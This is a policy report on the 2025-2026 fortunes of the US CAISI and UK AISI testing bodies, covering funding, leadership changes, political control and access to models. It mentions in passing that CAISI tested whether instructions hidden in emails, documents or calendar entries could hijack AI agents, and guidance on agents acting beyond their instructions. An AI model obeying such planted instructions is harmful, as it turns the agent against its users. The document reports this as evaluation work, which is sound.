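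The $10 million loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies improve their technology. It added about $5 million a year to the center's funding in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the loan and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press puts it at about eight times because it leaves the loan out.

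The loan covered spending only through September 2026. Unless something replaced it, the center began the new fiscal year with a third less money, just as its duties were growing.

The $27 million request consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of new models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The administration prepared it before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company initially gave it only to selected organizations. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. One draft bill would authorize $100 million for the center, Transformer reported, but in June 2026 a House procedural rule limited another bill to $20 million.

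IFP's $84 million figure is less certain. Its four main groups of tasks account for $52 million, and the other $32 million covers leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. IFP based its staffing estimates on comparisons with similar bodies and on conversations with people at AI evaluation organizations, who may favor a larger field. It also applied the same pay rate to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

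IFP's total is probably too low because IFP assumed that the center could use a set of tests for many years before a major update, leaving the engineers who built them free for other work. But in a table the center published in July 2026, all five models scored between 95% and 100% on the center's three mathematics tests, so those tests were no longer useful for comparing them. If other tests become outdated as quickly, the center will need to keep paying engineers to replace them. Even with the loan, the center had less than 60% of what IFP thought a limited version required.

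### Two directors in three months

The center's new director in April 2026 was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer reported that the White House had him removed after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Earlier that year, the administration had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

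Accounts differ. The Associated Press wrote that the administration hired Burns and then fired him within days. Mitchell said the plan for who would direct the center had changed, and a correction to the story withdrew the statement that Burns would leave the center. Burns may therefore have lost the director's job but stayed on the staff.

Either way, the removal was a warning to potential recruits. Most people who know how the most advanced models work learned it at a handful of companies. If a director can be removed for having worked at one of them, the center has fewer candidates, and those it wants have another reason to refuse.

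Chris Fall became director the same month. In May the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after release. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer. There were no reports that the agreements had ended.

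### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that gave other agencies the lead on a large part of the work CAISI had been doing. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process for models with advanced hacking skills:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of those skills. They had 60 days to do so.
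2. The NSA's director decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can volunteer such a model for examination, giving the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organizations such as power companies can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

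The order does not mention CAISI. It directs the three lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process. Its list of officials whom the NSA's director should consult before designating a model includes nobody from Commerce. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* put NIST alongside the agencies that had to develop the tests, but the order gives it only an advisory role.

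The order created a rival for CAISI's most prominent work without moving CAISI or changing its official duties, so the risk would not show on an organization chart. Some officials thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report.

There was a good case for giving the NSA a large role, because its staff know from experience which hacking skills matter and can use classified information that CAISI's unclassified tests can't. But the order covers only cyber skills. CAISI's mission still included models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but there was no similar classified process for testing them. The order also provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organizations should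 do the technical work.

The process was weaker than some officials had wanted. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still had influence with Trump, secured the shorter period and kept participation voluntary, according to Axios. The order also says it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. CAISI would therefore have depended on the companies' consent even if the order had put it in charge of the process.

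In practice, the new process did not exclude CAISI completely. By October 2026, Reuters was reporting that the center had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. It named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its results within government.

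A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, responding that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Transformer later treated the pause as fact. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News opened with the broader claim that the center had "stopped publishing its research".

That goes too far. According to the center's own list of publications, maintained by NIST, at least five items appeared between July and late November:

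- assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai
- an item on joint work with AISI, its British counterpart
- guidance on what to do when AI agents act outside their instructions
- draft guidance on human uplift studies, which appeared after the Associated Press story

Later in its story, the Associated Press wrote, more accurately, that the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed.

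The GLM-5.2 assessment even included results for closed American models. The center finished it on July 8 and released it on July 17, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The full document, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), compares the Chinese model with three from Anthropic and OpenAI on two tests of hacking skill:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
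|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

In ExploitBench, a model gets a flawed version of the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. CTF Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles. Five weeks after the reported instruction, the government published hacking scores for the strongest American models, including one that most people couldn't use.

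These scores were meant to show how far behind the Chinese model was. They do not replace a report on an American model that explains what its testers found dangerous, which safeguards failed and whether the company fixed them. The two full model assessments on the center's list from the year before the instruction were also about a Chinese company, DeepSeek, so it is hard to tell from the list alone what the pause held back. The DeepSeek assessments were seven months apart, and the assessment of GLM-5.2 came only 11 weeks after the second one, so an outsider might not have noticed a pause without the Wall Street Journal's report.

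The record is consistent with a pause that applied mainly to reports on new American models, or one that let officials approve exceptions. Either would limit CAISI's independence. If officials allow critical reports on foreign models but hold back those on American ones, readers will get a distorted picture even if every published number is correct.

### What the July assessment reveals about capacity

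The GLM-5.2 assessment is also the best public evidence of what CAISI's engineers could do that summer. They downloaded the model's weights, ran it on their own cloud servers, and checked their setup by reproducing two results published by its developer, Z.ai. The company had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that the model could not have seen in training.

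The team also built software that generates attacks tailored to each model. It tested whether instructions hidden in an email, a document or a calendar entry could trick an AI agent into working for an attacker. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open Chinese models, but not as long as the American ones.

For the three closed models, the companies had switched off the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests, but the models' trained refusals were still active. This gave testers more access than the public has, but less than they would have with the "helpful only" versions that AISI's staff consider necessary for finding everything a model can do. CAISI may have had those versions for other tests, since NIST says developers frequently supply them.

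The assessment used mostly automated methods, which are among the cheaper ways to test a model. The biology test, for instance, measured whether a model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail. It did not measure whether the answers were right, which also matters in judging whether the model would help a weapons maker. The assessment took about three weeks, so the center may not have had time for slower studies with human experts.

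### Tests that had little effect

In July CAISI was still testing new models and doing research, two sources familiar with its work told Transformer. Its staff included Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who had led model alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer wrote that the center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, though less than a third as many staff as AISI. It concluded that the center wasn't under threat but had been "sidelined".

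Its main evidence was the government's treatment of two Anthropic models. In mid-June the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, the version for general use. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* recounts that the government limited both to US citizens and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable. The decision to impose the controls formally belonged to the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department.

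CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which it attributed to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to reopen access. CAISI also had only a small role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

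This account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and people who feel ignored have a reason to talk to journalists. An evaluation can also influence a decision without anyone mentioning it, for example by ruling out an option before senior officials meet. Still, Transformer noted that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about these models listed several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The companies may have received CAISI's findings privately, but the contrast fits the claim that CAISI's work had little visible effect.

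The export control decisions also show that a testing center can pass some of the four tests of survival and fail others. In June 2026 CAISI had a budget, experts and access to models, and it was testing at the right time. But it had no dependable way to get its conclusions to the people making the decisions, even though it was part of the department that signed the order.

### Senator Budd's letter

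In a letter on June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, asked the administration to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He praised the center for exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, which had helped American companies avoid them. He supported the NSA's new role but argued that outside researchers and companies also benefit from published findings.

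Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, only received a copy. At least one senator therefore believed in June that the two White House officials controlled what the center published, almost four months before anyone reported that its staff would answer to them.

*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) released the letter four days later and included no reply from either official. The assessment of GLM-5.2 came out three weeks after the letter's date. The timing may be a coincidence, since Z.ai had released the model only ten days before Budd wrote and the center needed time to test it. But a report on the weaknesses of a Chinese model was the kind of work Budd had praised.

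In August, more members of Congress asked about the missing reports. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In Carpenter's terms, the center was gaining allies, though it tests OpenAI's models.

### Fall's resignation and an acting director

On July 20, three days after the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared, the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been at NIST for less than a month, also became acting head of CAISI.

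The official's explanation is plausible, because Raman had reportedly been reviewing candidates for several weeks. But Fall left within weeks of the new order, the publication pause and the export control decisions, and he may have had more than one reason for leaving. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks" but had not done so by November 8, almost 16 weeks later.

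Because Raman runs both NIST and CAISI, he can approve the center's spending and hiring without negotiating with anyone. The order's lead agencies must also consult Commerce through him, as NIST's director. But he has six laboratories to run as well, and if NIST's interests conflict with CAISI's, for instance over how to divide a tight budget, the center has no head of its own to argue its side.

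The number of experts who have left since July is harder to establish. The Associated Press reported "departures" without saying how many people had left or what jobs they had held. Transformer's description of the staff dates from July, so it can't show whether Christiano and his colleagues stayed through the autumn changes.

### Renaming the center again

Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports Trump's order to use the term "super intelligence". The order led to new names for both CAISI and the Pentagon's AI office. NIST had adopted the term on its main AI page by September 30, and CAISI had its longer name by mid-October.

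This change looks peripheral. NIST's mission statement for the center still begins by describing it as industry's main point of contact, in nearly the same words NIST used in June 2025. The new name was on NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the incident guidance that CAISI co-wrote in October.

The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including limiting what an agent can reach, preparing ways to shut it down quickly and telling the government when an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for. CAISI wrote it with the NSA and CISA, two of the agencies that Trump's June order had put ahead of CAISI four months earlier. So the agencies were cooperating, at least on methods, and CAISI could put its name to public work.

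### Reports of a line to the White House

The claim that CAISI's leaders now answer to the White House is based on two news reports that cite unnamed sources. In October, The Information cited a White House official on the plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It also cited a senior Commerce official who said Lutnick invited the two men in April to help manage the center.

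The Associated Press's November account of an informal request to CAISI officials relied on two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from retaliation. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, and neither report cited a written order.

One account describes three people moving to new posts, which would be a visible change, while the other describes an informal request, which could leave everyone's job title and desk unchanged. Both accounts fit two earlier pieces of evidence, the Wall Street Journal's report that Cairncross helped to order the publication pause and the address on Budd's letter. Together, they suggest that White House officials were probably directing some of CAISI's work by June. There is much less evidence on how far their control extends, or whether it includes individual test results.

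Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's openness to outside interests had already undermined trust in its oversight of AI. Burns's removal and the publication pause suggest that political considerations affect the center, but neither news report describes an official changing a result. The published assessment of GLM-5.2 can't show whether the White House interferes with findings, because its main conclusion, that a Chinese model trailed the best American ones, suited the administration.

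Testers could also face pressure to report more alarming findings. In June the administration restricted the models of a company it disliked. Officials who want to justify a restriction might prefer an alarming test result to a reassuring one. Testers would need protection from both kinds of pressure, and a rule aimed only at industry influence would not cover pressure from officials.

Supporters of the link hope it will bring CAISI more prominence and money. The hope is reasonable because the important decisions in June happened in and around the White House, while the center's experts were elsewhere.

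If Lutnick's April invitation led to joint management, though, the idea had already been tried for several months. During that time the center's tests had little effect on the export controls, its reports stopped for a while, and its director left. The appropriation was still $10 million in November. The invitation may have led to nothing until October, in which case the trial had barely begun. But so far there is clearer evidence that closeness to the White House has limited what CAISI can publish than that it has increased the center's influence.

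Other advisers were also competing for the president's attention. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar. He also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. In September he had called on AI companies to practice "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but by November the administration had not said who would check that they did, though CAISI would be an obvious candidate.

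The reported arrangement lost one of its two supervisors on November 19, when the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Davies needs the Senate's approval. Until she gets it, Clayton is to run the cyber office on top of his intelligence and AI duties, DiMolfetta (2026) reported four days later in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*.

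If CAISI's officials answer to whoever holds Cairncross's job, one of their supervisors is now the head of the US intelligence agencies. That could make it easier for them to get classified information about threats, but also make their findings more likely to stay secret. If the arrangement was personal to Cairncross, it may have lapsed. The center's public work continued, and its November draft on uplift studies is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

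## The UK AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

AISI had a quieter start than CAISI. Until July 2026 it stayed in one department and kept the same chief technology officer. By the end of September it had a new host and a new director, its chief technology officer had stepped back, and the White House had asked American companies to delay giving it new models.

### From Downing Street to GCHQ

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of AI development "was surprising even to them". A taskforce led by Ian Hogarth began work that summer, and Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November.

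According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to do so at the summit.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. He told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In organizational ecology's terms, that would make the change peripheral. But in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) also described changes to the work. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech, would take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and would run a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Its research on weapons and cyberattacks continued, so these changes adjusted the mission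 rather than replacing it.

According to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, before the renaming the science department had also planned a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked in a written question whether AISI would get statutory powers. She made no commitment and said expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

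That autumn, AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, became the science department's interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, took over as AISI's interim director. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the appointment was likely to strengthen AISI's ties with the intelligence agencies. Ilott's promotion may have mattered as much, because it gave AISI an ally in the department's senior ranks who knew how the unit worked.

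### An unusual unit inside a ministry

In June 2026, AISI had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, and £66 million a year in funding. Its leaders had unusual backgrounds for a ministry. Of the four executives named on its website before the transfer, Beaumont came from GCHQ, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team. The other two, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

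In August 2025 Leung also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that Leung would answer directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary and split the week between Downing Street and AISI. Leung could therefore take an unwelcome test result to the prime minister without going through the department. But this left AISI's chief technology officer with less time for the institute, and the arrangement depended on both Leung and the prime minister staying in their posts.

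### Pay and hiring exceptions

British law normally requires civil service posts to go to the winner of a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which enforces the rule, can allow exceptions when the service's needs justify them. AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

The commission responded by piloting "class approvals". The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) defines these as permission to make several exceptional appointments under set conditions, before the department knows whom it will appoint and without requesting approval for each one. At first, AISI could hire only a small number of people this way, for specified kinds of role and after technical and behavioral interviews. The commission's *Supporting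 urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says that the commission monitored the results and then raised the limit. The commission has since offered the method to other organizations.

The Institute sets pay under a separate exception to the government's usual pay framework for digital staff. AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement for people to attack models' safeguards, lists most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary is a standard civil service base plus a "technical allowance" that makes up about two-fifths to half of the total. At the top level the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, so a host that stopped paying the allowance would cut a senior scientist's salary almost in half without changing anyone's grade.

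The pay terms appear to have survived the transfer, because AISI was accepting applications on them until September 30, ten weeks after the government announced the move. It is less clear whether the hiring exception survived. The commission had granted it to the science department, which the government was abolishing, and the government has not publicly announced that the Cabinet Office inherited it. Renewal should be easy to get, since the same commission would decide and it already trusts AISI's process. But someone has to arrange it, and recruits used to a one-week process may not wait through a longer one.

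### The end of the science department

Andy Burnham announced the breakup of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, soon after becoming prime minister. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and digital services, telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and AISI went to the Cabinet Office.

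The UK government gave two main reasons for the move. The first was that technology and innovation were "not separate sectors of our economy", so the functions belonged in the departments where they could have the most direct effect. The second was that it wanted a stronger center of government that could spread AI across the civil service and promote growth. Neither reason has much to do with testing. AISI seems to have moved because it was part of the AI portfolio, and its new host, like its old one, is responsible for getting people to use AI.

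Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, called the breakup a mistake. The department had struggled for influence at first and had trouble filling senior digital posts, but by 2026 it was past the worst disruption of being set up and was beginning to work well. It could consider AI alongside other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now works across two departments, and the Government Digital Service belongs to neither. Dunlop argued that if Burnham thought the department was too weak, he should have given it more backing.

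Dunlop's figure of hundreds of millions of pounds comes from the institute's general research on restructuring whole departments, so AISI's share would be small. Lost time and attention are a greater danger to a small unit. Dunlop also noted that most of the department's functions were returning to where they had been before 2023, which may make their move easier, but AISI and the taskforce before it had never been part of another department.

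In the House of Lords, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that any organization like this would take 12 months to settle. "And 12 months is an eternity in AI," he said, equating it to three generations of the most advanced models. He asked for reassurance that AISI could maintain its momentum. The minister, Ruth Anderson, replied that AI now had a dedicated minister who attended cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Her reply addressed AISI's future influence but not the transition period Tarassenko had asked about.

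If Tarassenko's estimate of 12 months is right, the disruption will last until summer 2027, and AISI will have to test about three generations of models while its finance, hiring and security arrangements are changing.

### New leaders

Three of the four executives AISI had named on its website left their full-time posts or announced that they would leave during 2026:

| Leader | Post | Change | Reason given |
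|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Announced before the transfer that he would leave | Family reasons |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | Returned to GCHQ in August | End of an interim appointment |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Became part-time vice-chair at the end of September | Personal circumstances |

The transfer can't explain all of this. Irving had already announced his departure, and the science department was advertising for a permanent director in June, weeks before Burnham broke up the department. Of the three decisions, only Leung's came after the transfer, and Leung still advises the government's new AI taskforce on security. The Cabinet Office also announced a part-time fellowship for Leung at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and promised a new prime ministerial adviser on AI "in due course".

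The replacements know the institute well. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-serving government adviser who helped to set up AISI, became its director in August, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Burnikell's government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, traces his work at the institute back to the 2023 taskforce, where he was head of safety. He later ran the unit that does AISI's technical research and testing, so he is well placed to keep its methods going.

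But neither made his name as an AI researcher, and AISI had planned for a scientist to share the top job. AISI's June advertisement, *Director AISI*, describes the director and a chief research officer as "equal co-leaders". The director would handle policy, national security and operations for £100,000 to £162,500, while the chief research officer would decide the scientific direction. AISI's *Chief Research Officer* lists a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 for the second post, at least £67,500 more than the director could earn.

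AISI does not appear to have announced a chief research officer by the end of November. If the post is still empty, the institute has no outside scientist with the same authority as its director, and officials could increasingly decide which risks to test for. The search also shows how scarce such scientists are, since the department expected the director to stay for at least three years but asked the chief research officer for only one.

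### Seventeen days without early access

AISI's most serious problem since July came from outside the British government. In June a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organizations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

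Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on September 22, two days before the Politico report. Even a few days' wait could therefore prevent AISI from finding flaws before a model's public release.

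The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) concluded in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI could no longer take privileged access for granted, because it had no legal power to compel companies to share models.

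The transfer to the Cabinet Office probably didn't prompt the American office's request to see new models first. The same office had reportedly helped to pause CAISI's public reports in June, and it would have had the same reason to make the request if AISI had stayed in the science department. Being closer to the prime minister might have helped Britain get the request reversed, but the published accounts don't explain why the US dropped it.

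AISI could still test open models in the meantime. It found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Tests of open models had therefore become more informative about the latest closed models.

### Irving's account of earned freedom

Irving joined AISI from DeepMind and spent about two years there. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called it his favorite job to date and said he was leaving for family reasons. He planned to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, start a nonprofit research group and stay on as an adviser to AISI. He wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen over time, because when a team uses its "operating freedom" to produce results, people tend to give it more freedom.

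Irving was recruiting for AISI in the same essay, so he had a reason to be positive. But the hiring exception did follow the course he describes. The Civil Service Commission first allowed a few appointments, watched how AISI used them, and then allowed more, an approach it calls "earned autonomy". Carpenter found a similar pattern in American agencies, which gained a reputation for results before they gained the freedom to act.

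The September dispute is a harder test because AISI's record was nearly as good as it could have been. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that AISI's April evaluation of Mythos had shown that the model could exploit security weaknesses, and that other governments had asked to learn from the work. Five months later, AISI still lost early access to some models. Officials with the power to give AISI freedom had done so because they could see the value of its results. Those results gave it no leverage over a foreign government, or over a company that government might punish.

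The freedom AISI has earned also depends on the people who granted it. Ilott and the science department's personnel and finance staff had watched AISI succeed for more than two years, while their successors in the Cabinet Office know it mainly by reputation. AISI may have to prove itself again, although it has a much better record than it had in 2023.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about access in November. It praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a risk. It listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in Britain's safety framework. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human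 rights risks* (2026) had called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. A British law would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to refuse the White House's request, though it would also have left them facing conflicting demands from two governments.

### Answering to Parliament and the public

The committee that praised AISI in November had complained about it in September. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to de Zoete that the committee had asked in July for a meeting, for an inquiry into AI and work, and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when Parliament was in recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," and gave the institute eight days to reply.

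AISI changed hosts and directors while the request was waiting, which may have contributed to the late reply. But a busy office can mislay an invitation at any time, and one late reply is weak evidence. The delay matters mainly because AISI has no statutory duty to report to Parliament, so committees depend on its willingness to appear.

AISI has continued to publish. Its study of open models includes GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June, so AISI must have finished the study shortly before the transfer or after it. On November 30 the prime minister's office published a four-page letter to Burnham from AISI's leaders (AI Security Institute, 2026), and AISI posted it on its own website the same day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter is evidence that AISI's leaders can still write to the prime minister directly and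 publicly. The foot of AISI's web page still described the institute as part of the science department, four months after the government had announced the department's abolition.

### AISI and CAISI compared

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | About 200 in June 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's number |
| Director in November 2026 | In post since August | Acting since July |
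| Weaknesses credited to it in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models | Several | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |

AISI's lead in funding is much larger than its lead in staff, perhaps partly because it also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as intended, has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams.

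The credits in companies' reports are probably the best public measure of whether testing changes anything, because a company that names a weakness has at least accepted that it exists. The measure is imperfect because companies choose what to publish. AISI's larger staff would help it run the slow expert tests that find such weaknesses.

AISI has also had more influence on how others test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, and that several of them use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, as do evaluators in the United States. But the main developers AISI tests are American, and Britain has no law that would let it stop them from releasing a model. The US government can restrict American models, but when it did so in June, it apparently paid little attention to CAISI's tests.

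The Cabinet Office, AISI's new parent department, could also divert its staff from testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more to build up Britain's private testing industry, but warn against overstretching its technical staff by having them lead the government's own use of AI. The Cabinet Office is responsible for that work, and AISI's engineers will be among the most skilled people it employs. It could borrow a few of them for an urgent project without changing AISI's budget or headcount.

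### Too early to measure the transfer

By early December 2026, AISI had been under its new host for about four and a half months, and the transfer would have been hard to judge even from full personnel records. If 12% of its 100 or so technical staff leave in an ordinary year, the rate Kim found among new hires at technology companies, four or five would leave in that time without any transfer, and chance could easily make that seven or eight. An observer would need to see at least nine departures, which would have less than a 5% probability at the ordinary rate, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

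If the transfer had doubled the departure rate, nine departures would be expected, and the observer would have only slightly better than an even chance of noticing the increase. After a full year the chance would be nearly nine in ten. AISI doesn't publish such records, and the departures of three executives are weak evidence about the other hundred people.

Some staff would also leave later, as Kim found among the best-paid acquired employees. The institute's budget for this financial year was set before the transfer, so the first budget its new host can shape starts in April 2027. An unusually supportive prime minister could also delay any trouble, as predicted by the "liability of adolescence", the theory that early support protects new organizations from failure for a time.

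Other changes in 2026 make the comparison even harder. The UK got a new prime minister, and AISI got a new host department and a new director, all within weeks of one another. The White House then interfered with AISI's access to models. The science department's Sovereign AI Unit provides a partial check because it moved to the business department at the same time. If both units lose specialists at the same rate, the change of government or the breakup of the science department is a more likely cause than anything specific to the Cabinet Office.

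## Legal and organizational protections and how they have worked

No statute protects AISI or CAISI, so a minister or cabinet secretary can move either unit, change its duties or replace its head without asking the legislature. Congress has given some other expert bodies much stronger protection by insulating them within a parent agency, moving them out of it, or relaxing the rules on hiring their staff. Drafters usually wrote these protections to prevent a particular failure, and later officials have weakened agencies in ways the drafters didn't foresee.

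### FEMA inside Homeland Security

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US government's response to disasters, was independent until March 2003, when it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security. The department combined 22 agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The case for the merger resembled the case for consolidating AI testers. Terrorist attacks and natural disasters call for many of the same responders, and a large department could share information among them.

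FEMA soon lost money, functions and people. The department took part of FEMA's operating budget for shared costs and gave several of FEMA's grant programs to another office. In July 2005 Secretary Michael Chertoff announced that FEMA would also lose its remaining disaster preparedness work and concentrate on disaster response. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast the next month and killed well over 1,000 people. The Senate committee that investigated the slow federal response found that 15 to 20% of FEMA's posts had been vacant.

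The merger was only one of the causes. State and city officials made serious mistakes, and FEMA's head had little background in emergency management. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent. It then recovered its reputation under a more experienced director, without a change in status.

In October 2006 Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which kept FEMA in the department but made it a "distinct entity" with unusually specific protections:

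- The secretary may not use the department's general reorganization power on FEMA.
- The secretary may not substantially reduce FEMA's functions or its ability to perform them, or divert its assets to the continuing use of another part of the department.
- The administrator must know emergency management, have at least five years of executive experience and report directly to the secretary.

The Department of Homeland Security returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA in 2007. FEMA's response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 earned much better reviews than its response to Katrina, although FEMA was still part of the same department.

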